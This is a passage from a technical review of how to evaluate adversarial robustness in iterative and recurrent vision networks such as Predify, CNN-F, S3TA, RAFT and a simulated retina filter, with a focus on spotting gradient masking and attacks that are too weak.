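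*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also recommends comparing attacks image by image instead of by their averages. For a step curve, this shows whether iteration protects most images slightly or, as in the two-dimensional network, protects some and exposes others. A split of 20 images protected and 11 exposed is weak evidence of a net benefit, but if the attack is reliable, it does show that 11 images became easier to attack.

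A step curve with 16 points has 15 possible comparisons with step 0. If these were independent and robustness did not change across steps, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 would be 54%. The comparisons aren't independent, because they use the same images, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Choosing one comparison in advance, such as the first step against the last, avoids the problem. The shared images also tend to make step curves smooth even when they are imprecise, because an unusually easy sample raises every point together.

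These intervals account only for the choice of images, not for differences between training runs or failures of the attack. If an attack misses many adversarial examples, the measured robustness is too high, and testing more images narrows the interval without correcting the error.

### Signs that a curve reflects a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues published a longer checklist that covers the same ground. Several of the signs are visible in budget and step curves, or in a comparison between them:

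- Success doesn't reach 100% at huge budgets. With an L∞ budget of 1, an attacker can replace an image with any other image, including one from the target class. Even a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network can give that grey image only one label, so its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most 10%.
- Success falls as the budget grows.
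- Accuracy under attack is above clean accuracy. The attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so a competent attack can't raise accuracy. The comparison has to use clean accuracy at the same readout step. A targeted attack may produce a small excess by accidentally pushing a misclassified image into its true class, and counting the unchanged image among the attacker's options removes it.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more. A single-step attack that beats an iterative one, or random sampling that finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack found none, is suspicious for a similar reason.
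- Success is still rising with the number of attack steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number and checking that success stays the same.

The designers' evaluation of AI-Guardian, a published defence for image classifiers, showed two of these signs. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) reports that attacks in that evaluation stayed below 30% success at an L∞ budget of 2.0, twice the whole range of pixel values, and that at several points in the plots a larger budget lowered the success rate. A new attack then reached 92% targeted success at a budget of 0.25.

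In Dong and colleagues' results, an ensemble defence kept 12.2% accuracy under an iterative white-box attack but only 2.4% under a score-based black-box attack with the same budget of 8/255. It is less informative when the white-box attack is the stronger one, because black-box attacks have weaknesses of their own. For example, a defence that adds random noise inside the network kept 79.7% accuracy under the score-based attack NES but only 23.5% under a white-box attack that averaged over the noise.

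For an iterative network, the evaluator needs to repeat these checks at different readout steps. Doubling the number of attack steps is especially useful. If doubling adds nothing to attack success at readout step 1 but adds 10 points at readout step 16, at least part of the fall in the step curve comes from unfinished attacks. The 16-step model of Zoran and colleagues would have failed this check at 250 attack steps, because targeted attack success was still rising.

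Large budgets are worth testing even when nobody cares about robustness to them, because they can help distinguish between explanations for a drop in attack success at a smaller budget. In the invented curve from earlier, suppose that success at ε = 1 falls from 50% at step 0 to 40.6% at step 8. The midpoint may have moved to 1.1. Or robustness may not have changed, but the attack now fails on about 19% of the images at any budget, for example because their gradients have vanished.

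| Budget ε | Step 0 | Step 8, midpoint moved to 1.1 | Step 8, attack fails on 19% of images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 91.6% | 76.4% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 80.9% |

Unlike a step curve at ε = 1, a budget curve at step 8 can separate these explanations, because it approaches 100% under only one of them. But reaching 100% doesn't prove that the attack is good. If the true midpoint is 1, an attack that finds perturbations 10% larger than necessary on every image would produce the same curve as an optimal attack on a model whose true midpoint is 1.1. Only a stronger attack, or more attack steps, could expose that error.

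A network can also pass all the usual checks. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports the expected results for an adversarially trained classifier. Its accuracy falls from 43.65% at 8/255 to 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and 0% at 64/255. At 8/255, weaker attacks leave accuracy higher: 76.31% for a single-step attack and 59.17% for a transfer attack. Random sampling found no adversarial examples, but it tried only 100 points per image, far fewer than the 100,000 or more that Athalye and colleagues suggest.

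Such results rule out only some kinds of failure. Popovic and colleagues examined a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights. Its designers had reported none of the five signs. At a budget of 4/255, the defence appeared to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 noise samples, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without the defence. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a failure that occurs without randomness. When one term of the attacker's loss has a much larger gradient than the other, it can push the attack in a poor direction even though every gradient is correct. The paper tested four defences with this problem. None showed a clear sign of masked gradients, although earlier attacks had made them look more robust than they were.

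## Predictive coding and generative feedback networks

Predictive coding is a theory from neuroscience that the brain perceives by continually predicting its sensory input and using the prediction errors to revise its interpretation. In the version that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard introduced in 1999, each level of the visual system predicts the activity of the level below, which sends back mainly the prediction errors. Researchers have built image classifiers on this principle, hoping that a network that compares its interpretation with the image will recover from small perturbations. During an attack, however, the network has only the perturbed image for this comparison.

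### The update in Predify

Choksi and colleagues took two standard ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, and divided them into five and eight blocks of layers. They gave each block a feedback layer that reconstructs the activity of the block below, or the image itself in the case of the lowest block. Write e_n for the activity of block n, with e_0 for the image, F_n for the block's ordinary computation and d_n for the reconstruction of e_n from the block above. One inference step updates the blocks from bottom to top:

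e_n(t+1) = β F_n(e_{n−1}(t+1)) + λ d_n(t) + (1 − β − λ) e_n(t) − α ∇E_{n−1}(t).

- The feedforward drive, weighted by β, is what the original classifier would compute from the block below.
- The feedback, weighted by λ, is the prediction of this block's activity from the block above.
- The memory term keeps part of the block's activity from the previous step.
- The error correction, weighted by α, uses E_{n−1}, the mean squared error in the reconstruction of the block below. It moves e_n in the direction that reduces this error.

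In the attack experiments, β was 0.8, λ was 0.1 and α was 0.01 in every block, which leaves a weight of 0.1 for memory. Suppose a unit has a feedforward drive of 1.0, a feedback prediction of 0.6, a current activity of 0.9 and an error gradient of 5. Its new activity is 0.80 + 0.06 + 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.90.

The image stays fixed as e_0, so this is a recall network, and a perturbation enters it again at every step. Information from the image reaches the top block within one step, because each block uses the already updated activity of the one below. Feedback moves down only one block per step. The top block's activity from step 0 first affects the lowest block at step 4 in VGG16 and at step 7 in EfficientNetB0. The first few points of a step curve therefore mostly reflect feedback between neighbouring blocks.

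The coefficients also limit how much the feedback can correct. Without the error term, a block with fixed inputs settles at 8/9 of its feedforward drive plus 1/9 of its feedback. If an attack raises the feedforward drive by 1 and the feedback still predicts the clean value exactly, the block settles 0.89 above its clean activity. In a linear network with such perfect feedback to every block except the top one, 62% of the attack's effect would reach the output with five blocks and 44% with eight, so the attacker would need 1.6 or 2.3 times the budget, respectively, to have the same effect. Real feedback comes from blocks that the attack has already altered, so the benefit should be smaller.

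### Why the feedback learns only to reconstruct

Choksi and colleagues froze the pretrained classifiers and trained only the feedback layers to reconstruct activity on clean images after a single forward pass, without labels or an unrolled loop. Training took seven to eight hours on one graphics processor. It did not use the coefficients, so a user can change them afterwards without retraining.

Their choice was partly a response to a predictive coding network that Wen and colleagues published in 2018, which learned its feedback weights by classifying images. Its apparent improvement over steps came from seven separately trained models. Choksi and colleagues reran its code on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that the baseline, an ordinary network, was also weak. It had about 60% accuracy, but minor changes to its learning-rate schedule raised this to 70%. Extra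 normalisation layers brought it to an average of 72%, level with the recurrent network. The same layers gave the recurrent network no comparable gain.

The loop in Wen's network also failed to do predictive coding. Its total reconstruction error grew exponentially from step to step, although the updates should have reduced it. Choksi and colleagues suggest that training rewarded only a correct answer at the last step, so the earlier states could be anything that led to it. One version of the network also sent errors upwards through the feedforward weights, which assumes that these match the feedback weights, but its training didn't ensure that they did. A second version tied the two sets of weights, but its reconstruction error didn't fall steadily either.

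When Choksi and colleagues trained the network to classify correctly at every step, it performed well but hardly improved across steps. A network like the original is of little use for studying robustness at early steps, because its clean accuracy there is at chance and an attack can hardly lower it. Predify avoids this problem because its networks are already working classifiers at step 0.

### Effects on random noise

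Before attacking their networks, Choksi and colleagues tested them on ImageNet images with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random value to each pixel value. These are the accuracies at the first and last steps:

| Noise level (σ) | VGG16, step 0 | VGG16, step 15 | EfficientNetB0, step 0 | EfficientNetB0, step 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 71.63% | 71.47% | 77.29% | 75.35% |
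| 0.5 | 35.61% | 38.59% | 57.66% | 56.24% |
| 0.75 | 16.69% | 18.46% | 37.11% | 41.05% |
| 1.0 | 5.59% | 7.05% | 17.03% | 23.59% |

Iteration helped VGG16 at all three noise levels. It helped EfficientNetB0 only under heavy noise, and made its result more than a point worse at σ = 0.5.

Choksi and colleagues attribute the gains to the feedback layers, which they say pull activity towards the patterns that clean images produce because they were trained only on clean images. In every block of both networks, the activity for a noisy image moved closer to the activity for its clean version over the steps. The evidence from reconstructed images is weaker. For noisy inputs at σ = 1, the distance between VGG16's reconstruction and the clean image shrank by 6% over 15 steps, compared with 2% for clean inputs. In EfficientNetB0 it shrank by about 1% in both cases, yet this network gained the most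 accuracy, so its improvement must have come mainly from the higher blocks.

The results also depended on the coefficients. With the default values, iteration reduced errors on several kinds of added noise but not on average across ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 19 image corruptions such as blur. Iteration reduced the average error on ImageNet-C only after Choksi and colleagues had tuned the coefficients on noisy images. The attack study used the default values.

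### The attack study

Choksi and colleagues ran only targeted attacks, using Foolbox, a library of standard attacks. They selected images that the network classified correctly at every step and kept one target class per image.

| Attack | Norm | Network | Images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic iterative method | L∞ | Both | 1,000 each |
| PGD with a random start | L2 | EfficientNetB0 | 1,000 |
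| HopSkipJump | L∞ | EfficientNetB0 | 100 |

For both networks and all three attacks, attack success rates tended to fall as the network ran for more steps, with reversals at a few budgets. The paper reports these rates only in plots and does not quantify the improvement. It describes the budget curves as moving "slightly to the right", which means an attacker needs a slightly larger budget at later steps. The main plots make this small shift easier to see by showing the change since step 0 at budgets near the steepest part of each curve.

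Choksi and colleagues do not specify whether they computed a new perturbation for each inference step or computed one and read the network's answer at every step. If they built a single perturbation for step 0, the falling attack success would show only that attacks transfer imperfectly between steps, as they did in the two-dimensional example. New perturbations seem more likely, because Choksi and colleagues conclude that later steps require a larger perturbation. They also report fixing the target class across steps, which they would not need to mention if there were only one attack per image.

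The other open detail is how the attack's gradient passed through the error-correction term, which is itself a gradient. For a linear feedback layer with weights W and a lower block with K values, it is

∇E_{n−1} = (2/K) Wᵀ(W e_n − e_{n−1}).

An attacker who unrolls the network has to differentiate this expression again, with respect to both e_n and e_{n−1}. By default, PyTorch, the library behind Predify, treats such an inner gradient as a constant, so both derivatives drop out of the attack. The attacker's gradient would then be exact at step 0 but slightly wrong at every later step, so attacks would weaken over the steps even if robustness stayed the same.

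The coefficient of 0.01 doesn't guarantee that the error is negligible, because Predify also multiplies the inner gradient by K/√C, which can be large. Here C is the number of values in the lower block that a unit is connected to. An evaluator could find out whether the error is negligible by changing a few pixels slightly and comparing the change in the output with the change predicted from the gradient.

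HopSkipJump uses only labels, so neither problem with gradients affects it, and its success rate also fell over the inference steps. This is the study's best evidence that the gain is real, but it comes from only 100 images and one network. Choksi and colleagues don't report the counts needed for a paired test between inference steps. They also don't report the number of attack steps or queries, and an attack that stops too early could also produce a small shift in success rate.

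Even if the reported gain is accurate, it is modest. Choksi and colleagues write that their networks "remain far from state-of-the-art adversarial defenses". They attribute this to the lack of adversarial training and attack-specific tuning, and expect that adding them would help. They also had trouble extending the method to ResNets because they couldn't find one set of coefficients that worked for every type of noise.

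### Which term provides the robustness

Predify's update combines feedback with error correction, and an attack on the whole network can't show which of them matters. In *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021) separated the two in a small classifier with three convolutional layers. They unrolled it for 10 inference steps, ran targeted L∞ attacks using the basic iterative method and PGD with a random start, and measured the median perturbation needed to fool the network.

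| Terms in the update | Feedforward | Feedback | Memory | Error correction | Perturbation needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedforward only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Baseline |
| Error correction added | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 or 2 | Similar to baseline |
| Equal feedback | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | Larger |
| Strong feedback | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | Larger |

Adding error correction to the networks with feedback made them slightly less robust. Alamia and colleagues think this is because the prediction errors emphasise the perturbation, which the feedback layers never learned to predict. The formula above supports this for the lowest block, where e_{n−1} is the attacked image and the correction pushes the block to represent that image more faithfully, including the attacker's changes. Error correction is the part of the update most characteristic of predictive coding, since error signals are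 the main route from lower levels to higher ones in Rao and Ballard's original model. If the result is right, the network's robustness comes from averaging feedforward activity with top-down predictions, and error correction doesn't contribute to it.

The feedback in this experiment was also much stronger than in the Predify attack study. By the same calculation as before, feedback makes up half of a block's settled state in the equal configuration and 5/8 in the strong one, compared with 1/9 in Predify. Stronger feedback might therefore make the ImageNet networks more robust, but it would probably reduce their clean accuracy somewhat.

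Weaker gradients could explain part of the difference between the configurations. Alamia and colleagues ran every network for 10 steps to keep the depth constant. But nothing carries over between steps in the feedforward-only network, so the attacker's gradient passes only through the last step, whereas it passes through all 10 in the networks with feedback. Both attacks use gradients, so a decision-based attack on the same networks would be a useful check.

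*On the role of feedback in image recognition under noise*, the journal version (Alamia, Mozafari and colleagues, 2022), reports that when an optimiser chose the coefficients, networks relied more on top-down predictions as the noise increased. In deeper networks, this effect was greatest in the lower layers. Adversarial perturbations are usually much smaller than the noise in these experiments, so tuning on random noise the size of a perturbation would presumably select weak feedback, even if strong feedback were better against an attacker.

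### The self-consistency loop of CNN-F

CNN-F, the feedback network of Huang and colleagues, combines a loop of this kind with adversarial training. It is based on a generative model of how a class label could produce an image's features. Latent variables between the label and the features specify which units are active and which position is selected in each pooling window (a small region from which the network keeps only one value). The network's state is self-consistent when the label, the latent variables and the features are each the most probable given the other two.

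The network looks for such a state as follows:

1. Several convolutional layers encode the image as a set of features h.
2. An ordinary forward pass from h produces class scores and latent variables.
3. The feedback path generates a new set of features g from these scores and latent variables.
4. The network moves h part of the way towards g, by h(t+1) = h(t) + η(g − h(t)).
5. Another forward pass from the new h updates the scores and latent variables, and the network returns to move 3.

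After the first pass, CNN-F's activation functions also depend on the feedback. A standard ReLU outputs its input f if f is positive and zero otherwise. A CNN-F unit does the same when the feedback is zero or positive, but applies the rule to −f when the feedback is negative. If f = 2, the output jumps from 2 to 0 when the feedback drops below zero, and the derivative with respect to the feedback is zero on both sides of the jump, so an attacker who unrolls the loop has to approximate some of the gradients.

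CNN-F encodes the image once, so it is closer to an autonomous network than Predify is. The network that Huang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 used η = 0.1 and two iterations, which leaves 81% of the original encoding in h. The feedback supplies the rest, but it starts from the scores for the attacked image. If the wrong class scores highest, the generated features may favour that class too. To counter this, Huang and colleagues added a loss during adversarial training that pushed the features generated from an attacked image towards those of the clean image.

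### CNN-F without adversarial training

Huang and colleagues first trained a small CNN-F on clean images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. It was more robust than an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) to attacks with the fast gradient sign method and 40-step PGD.

They varied the number of iterations in both training and inference. Networks trained with more iterations were more robust. When a single network trained with five iterations was tested on attacked images, its predictions improved with each further iteration it ran, and they improved more for larger perturbations.

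However, the attacks in these plots targeted the network's first output, because Huang and colleagues found this more effective than attacking end to end. This favored later iterations, which were further from the attacked step. Some of the improvement may come from the decision boundary moving away from where the attacker aimed, rather than from the feedback removing the perturbation. The end-to-end attack would have avoided this problem if it had been as strong.

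Huang and colleagues also studied how the loop corrects a mistake, using Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions with the most influence on a classification. In their examples of attacked images, the highlighted region at first covered the whole object or the whole picture, then narrowed to specific features as the prediction became correct. Choksi, Zalaffi and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the impact of brain-inspired predictive coding dynamics*, have since applied the same kind of method to networks built with Predify. Such pictures can suggest what feedback does to the network's activity, but measuring robustness still requires a strong attack.

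### CNN-F with adversarial training

For the main comparison, Huang and colleagues trained both CNN-F and an ordinary CNN on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, they used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and averaged the accuracies over three training runs. They took CNN-F's prediction either from its last iteration or from the average of all its outputs.

| Attack | Ordinary CNN | CNN-F, last output | CNN-F, averaged outputs |
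| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.09% | 78.68% | 80.27% |
| PGD on the first output | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |
| PGD end to end | 42.31% | 49.35% | 55.02% |
| SPSA on the first output | 66.61% | 68.75% | 71.56% |
| SPSA end to end | 66.61% | 51.46% | 58.83% |
| Transfer from the ordinary CNN | – | 66.19% | 67.09% |

The ordinary CNN has only one output, so its accuracy is the same under both versions of an attack. Huang and colleagues compare the lowest accuracy in each column, and CNN-F's is six to seven points higher. On Fashion-MNIST, with a budget of 0.1 and one iteration, the same comparison gives 78.34% or 79.55% for CNN-F and 77.09% for the ordinary CNN, a gain of one to two and a half points.

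The SPSA results on CIFAR-10 cast doubt on the larger gain. SPSA needs no backpropagation through the loop. When it attacks the last output, and CNN-F is scored on that same output, CNN-F keeps 51.46% accuracy, 15 points less than the ordinary CNN. Under end-to-end PGD, CNN-F is seven points ahead. PGD lowers the ordinary CNN's accuracy by 24 points more than SPSA does, but lowers CNN-F's by only two points more. The likeliest explanation is that the gradients through the loop are poor, as Huang and colleagues suggest for the end-to-end attack. If PGD had the same advantage over SPSA on CNN-F as on the ordinary CNN, CNN-F's accuracy would fall to about 27%, well below the ordinary CNN's. The two networks may differ in other ways, so 27% isn't an estimate of the true figure, but it shows how much further a stronger attack might lower accuracy.

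Another experiment in the paper is further evidence that the end-to-end attacks are unreliable. Huang and colleagues varied where the feedback path ends. In the main version it ends after the fifth block of layers, and in two other versions it continues down to the fourth or third block, which puts more of the network inside the loop. These are the accuracies for the last output:

| Feedback ends after | PGD on the first output | PGD end to end | SPSA end to end |
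| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block 5 | 48.90% | 49.35% | 51.46% |
| Block 4 | 47.97% | 56.40% | 58.75% |
| Block 3 | 46.03% | 60.48% | 64.14% |

The attack on the first output shows that the version ending at block 3 has a robust accuracy of at most 46.03%, so end-to-end PGD missed working perturbations for at least 14% of the images. Someone who ran only end-to-end attacks would not see this and would conclude that a longer feedback path makes the network much more robust. SPSA missed even more working perturbations than PGD, so poor backpropagated gradients can't be the whole problem. The final output may also change too abruptly with the input for a search based on small differences.

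Huang and colleagues suggest choosing a network with high accuracy under end-to-end attacks if the attacker cannot access the outputs of intermediate iterations. But an attacker who can backpropagate through the loop has the network's weights and can compute the first output with a single forward pass. The restriction makes sense only for an attacker who has to query the network from outside, and the SPSA results are the relevant ones for that case.

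Three other features of the comparison probably favour CNN-F. First, CNN-F was trained on adversarial examples from seven-step PGD on its first output, the same kind of attack that gave its lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10. Second, its training included losses on clean images and on reconstructed features that the ordinary CNN's didn't, so feedback at inference may not account for the whole gain. A reviewer of Huang and colleagues' paper similarly asked whether some other form of regularisation could give similar results. Third, the lowest figure in each column comes from the best single attack. Per-image scoring could lower the figures for CNN-F more, because it was attacked with two versions each of PGD and SPSA, and the ordinary CNN with only one of each.

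Another reviewer asked whether an attack could be designed specifically for CNN-F. Such an attack could start the end-to-end search from the perturbation that the first-output attack found, and keep that perturbation if the search finds nothing better. This attack can't be weaker than the first-output attack, and it needs little extra computation because there are only two iterations to unroll. The attacker could also average the gradient over many slightly different copies of the image, which would smooth out the jumps in the activation functions.

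## Sequential attention and iterative refinement in vision

People take in a scene through a series of glances, and some vision networks imitate this by returning to the image several times before producing an output. S3TA, the sequential attention model of Zoran and colleagues, encodes the image once and selects which parts of that fixed encoding to read at each step. CNN-F also encodes the image once, but it changes the encoding from step to step.

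### How S3TA reads an image

A 152-layer convolutional network, ResNet-152, turns the image into a 28 × 28 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. Of these, 32 form a key, which the model uses to find relevant positions, and the other 2,016 form a value, the content it reads there. S3TA adds 64 numbers to each that encode the location. A controller, which is an LSTM (a recurrent network with a memory), then does the following at each inference step:

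1. It produces four queries from its current state.
2. It compares each query with the keys at all 784 positions and turns the matches into an attention map, a set of weights that add up to 1.
3. It averages the values using these weights, which gives one answer per query.
4. It updates its state with the answers, and a small output network converts the state into class scores.

A perturbation alters the grid once, and the controller reads from that grid at every step, so the loop behaves like a recall network. Extra steps add little computation because the ResNet runs only once. Each answer can draw on the whole image, so Zoran and colleagues expected localized perturbations to have less effect.

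### The 2019 results

Zoran and colleagues trained separate models with 2, 4, 8 and 16 inference steps, all on adversarial examples from a 10-step targeted PGD attack. They then attacked the models on ImageNet with random target classes and an L∞ budget of 16/255. The baseline was a ResNet-152 with the same kind of adversarial training.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, 100 attack steps | Success, 100 attack steps | Accuracy, 1,000 attack steps | Success, 1,000 attack steps |
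| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 70.66% | 36.91% | 43.48% | 29.50% | 55.84% |
| S3TA, 2 steps | 72.30% | 40.13% | 40.31% | 33.97% | 50.40% |
| S3TA, 4 steps | 72.48% | 42.54% | 39.37% | 37.99% | 47.50% |
| S3TA, 8 steps | 72.14% | 42.63% | 39.06% | 38.48% | 47.09% |
| S3TA, 16 steps | 72.54% | 44.19% | 38.83% | 38.70% | 48.16% |

In its main comparison, the paper claims that the 16-step model is more robust against 1,000 attack steps than the ResNet is against 100. The 16-step model is more accurate, at 38.70% against 36.91%, but its lead is no larger than on clean images. The attack also reaches its target more often against the 16-step model, on 48.16% of images compared with 43.48% for the ResNet. When both face the same attack of 100 steps or more, every S3TA model does better than the ResNet on both measures. With 10 attack steps, S3TA is still more accurate, but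 the attack reaches its target slightly more often than it does against the ResNet.

Most of the benefit comes from the model's first four steps. With 1,000 attack steps, accuracy rises by 4.5 points from the ResNet to the 2-step model and by another 4.0 points from 2 steps to 4. Going from 4 steps to 16 adds only 0.7 points, and the 16-step model has a higher attack success rate than the 8-step one.

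The 2-step model makes little use of recurrence. It computes its first query before it receives any information about the image, so only the second query can depend on the image. Its advantage over the ResNet therefore probably comes more from the attention mechanism, or from the changes that Zoran and colleagues made to the ResNet inside S3TA to get a finer grid, than from repeated attention steps.

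### Is there a computational race?

Zoran and colleagues describe their results as a "computational race", in which a defender can counter a longer attack by running more inference steps. Some of the figures fit this description, with eight times as many inference steps offsetting 40 times as many attack steps. The 2-step model kept 36.56% accuracy under 250 attack steps, and the 16-step model kept about the same, 36.96%, under 10,000 (measured on a sample of 2,200 images).

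But the models with different step counts were trained separately, and the 16-step model also had its own training schedule. Because it was hard to train, Zoran and colleagues trained it on its fourth output for 35 epochs, then on its eighth for another 35, and finally on its sixteenth. A fairer test would attack the 16-step model at its own steps 2, 4, 8 and 16, with a new perturbation for each.

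Training against a stronger attack also improved robustness more than adding inference steps did. When Zoran and colleagues trained the 16-step model against 30 attack steps instead of 10, its accuracy under 1,000 attack steps rose from 38.70% to 46.11%, but its clean accuracy fell by 8 points. The 7.4-point gain is larger than the 4.7-point gap between the 2-step and 16-step models.

The other problem is that the attack stopped improving long before it had found all the perturbations that work. On the model trained against 30 attack steps, going from 250 to 10,000 attack steps lowered accuracy by less than half a point. A hundred random restarts of a 1,000-step attack lowered it by about one point. Yet replacing PGD's signed updates with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value, lowered it by ten:

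| Network, trained against 30 attack steps | PGD, 250 attack steps | Adam, 250 attack steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 37.56% | 26.38% |
| Denoising network (the previous best) | 44.19% | 32.99% |
| S3TA, 16 steps | 46.65% | 36.83% |

S3TA kept its advantage over the other two networks under the Adam attack, which was better than PGD. Zoran and colleagues didn't run the Adam attack on the 2-, 4- and 8-step models, so we don't know whether the smaller differences between step counts would also hold. In a footnote, they concede that PGD is "not necessarily the most suited attack for sequential models" and that they used it for lack of a better one.

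They checked for masked gradients in two ways. First, they plotted the loss around an image. The surfaces looked smooth for the 4-step and 16-step models, but each plot covers only two directions, the one PGD found and a random one. Second, they ran the gradient-free attack SPSA on 1,000 images. It left S3TA with 59.6% accuracy and reached the target class on 1.9% of images, with similar results for the other two networks. Even with some 819,000 queries per image, SPSA was weaker than ten steps of PGD, which left 55.08% accuracy, so it could have exposed only very severe masking.

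In one adversarial image with the target class "bloodhound", some of the model's attention heads moved from the main object to background branches that vaguely resembled a dog. Other perturbations produced a recognisable animal across a large part of the picture, more often with S3TA than with the ResNet. These images suggest that an adaptive attack might be stronger if its loss included a term that rewards moving the attention maps, instead of relying on the class scores alone to find such distractions.

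Attack methods have improved since 2019. AutoPGD and the DLR loss appeared in 2020, and both would be natural additions to these tests. But newer evaluations aren't always more thorough. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) uses L∞ PGD with a budget of 0.1 but only five attack steps of 2/255. Those steps can change a pixel value by at most 0.04, so the attack can't reach most of the allowed perturbations from any one starting point. Ten of the paper's eleven adversarial attacks use 10 steps or fewer, whereas Zoran and colleagues used up to 10,000.

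### Refining an estimate of motion

RAFT is a network that estimates optical flow, the apparent movement of each point between two video frames, and refines its estimate over repeated passes on the same pair. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared RAFT with a model of the fly's visual system. They ran RAFT with 1, 6 or 12 refinement steps and trained a small classifier on its internal features to judge whether an approaching object would hit the observer.

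The attacker could change only the object's surface texture, a 128 × 128 pattern that stays the same throughout the video. The PGD attack used 100 steps and two random restarts, and the researchers ran 15 attacks per condition. They measured robustness as the area under the budget curve, scaled so that perfect accuracy at every budget gives 1. They also retrained RAFT on the coarse, hexagonally sampled images that the fly model receives.

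| Network and attack | 1 step | 6 steps | 12 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAFT, L∞ PGD | 0.674 | 0.703 | 0.793 |
| RAFT, L2 PGD | 0.625 | 0.657 | 0.766 |
| Retrained RAFT, L∞ PGD | 0.631 | 0.651 | 0.632 |
| Retrained RAFT, L2 PGD | 0.531 | 0.516 | 0.524 |

The original RAFT gained little robustness between 1 and 6 steps and much more between 6 and 12. Carlini-Wagner attacks also succeeded less often with each increase in steps, and at 12 steps none of them misled the network on the required 80% of frames. But robustness to the gradient-free attack NES hardly changed (0.784 with 1 step and 0.803 with 12), and robustness to textures transferred from other networks didn't change. In the retrained version, extra steps had little or no consistent effect. Garcia-Duran and colleagues call repeated refinement a "candidate" for robustness to white-box attacks.

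Masked gradients would produce this pattern. Backpropagating through 12 steps is harder than through one, which weakens gradient-based attacks but not gradient-free ones. RAFT's public code also blocks the gradient through the previous flow estimate at each refinement step, so an attack that keeps this code has a complete gradient at 1 step but an incomplete one at 12. However, the retrained version presumably has the same block and showed no gain, so the block can't be the whole explanation.

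Real robustness could produce the same pattern if the black-box attacks were too weak to reveal it. NES used only 15 random samples per attack step to estimate a gradient over 16,384 texture values, whereas Zoran and colleagues used 4,096 random directions per attack step. If all the texture values matter about equally, an estimate from 15 samples has a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 with the true gradient. An attack this weak might do equally badly whether the network runs for 1 step or 12, whatever its true robustness at each.

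One comparison suggests gradient masking. At 12 steps, L∞ robustness was 0.741 against textures transferred from other networks, lower than the 0.793 against PGD on the network itself. If the transferred textures stayed within the same budgets, PGD must have missed some textures that work. At 6 steps, PGD was the stronger attack, as is normal, with robustness at 0.703 under PGD and 0.744 under transfer. If we use the lower figure at each step count, the gain from 6 to 12 steps shrinks from 0.090 to 0.038. It might shrink further if the researchers kept the most damaging texture for each video.

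A stronger gradient-free attack could show whether the extra robustness at 12 steps is real. An evaluator would first increase the number of NES samples until the attack matched PGD at 1 step, where the gradient is most reliable, and then run both attacks at 12 steps with the same budget. If NES then did much better than PGD, unreliable gradients would explain the extra robustness. If both attacks became less effective by the same amount, the robustness would probably be real. Starting the 12-step PGD attack from the best textures found at 1 and 6 steps is a check that takes less compute.

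The gain, if it is real, applies to only some kinds of disturbance. The 12-step version was the best of the three against noise and flicker in the video frames, but the worst against fog and a shaking camera. Each result also comes from a single trained network, so the error bars don't include variation between training runs.

### A simulated retina in front of a classifier

In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues passed gradients through their recurrent component, and its protection disappeared.

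Their component is a filter that processes the image before an ordinary classifier sees it. Each pixel drives one simulated light-sensitive cell, and electrical connections called gap junctions pull the voltages of neighbouring cells together. With V_i for the voltage of cell i, the simulation follows

C dV_i/dt = −g_L (V_i − E) + g_gap · sum over neighbours j of (V_j − V_i) + I_i,

where C is the cell's capacitance, g_L and E describe a leak that pulls the voltage towards a resting value, g_gap is the strength of the gap junctions, and I_i is the current that the pixel produces. The filter runs for 600 inference steps and passes on each cell's peak voltage.

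Yue and colleagues trained three classifiers on filtered greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Under a 30-step PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 0.03, the classifiers kept 44% to 68% accuracy, while JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, two standard ways of cleaning up images, left accuracy at about 10%. Training with random black and white pixels raised the classifiers' accuracy to 69% to 85%.

In these tests, however, the attacker computed the perturbation without passing gradients through the filter, so the attack was transferred from a static copy. The noise-trained ResNet-50 had 75.71% accuracy under a single-step attack of size 0.015 but 83.09% under PGD, which had twice the budget and 30 steps. Higher accuracy under the stronger attack is a warning sign that the tests may overstate robustness. Presumably PGD fitted its perturbation so closely to the unfiltered classifier that it transferred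 worse.

When Yue and colleagues rewrote the filter as a recurrent network and backpropagated through it, both attacks succeeded and the filter no longer improved robustness. They concluded that the gap junctions probably "mask the true gradient". They defended the original design by arguing that the brain sends no feedback from the cortex to the retina. But an attacker who has the network's weights can compute the gradient without such feedback.

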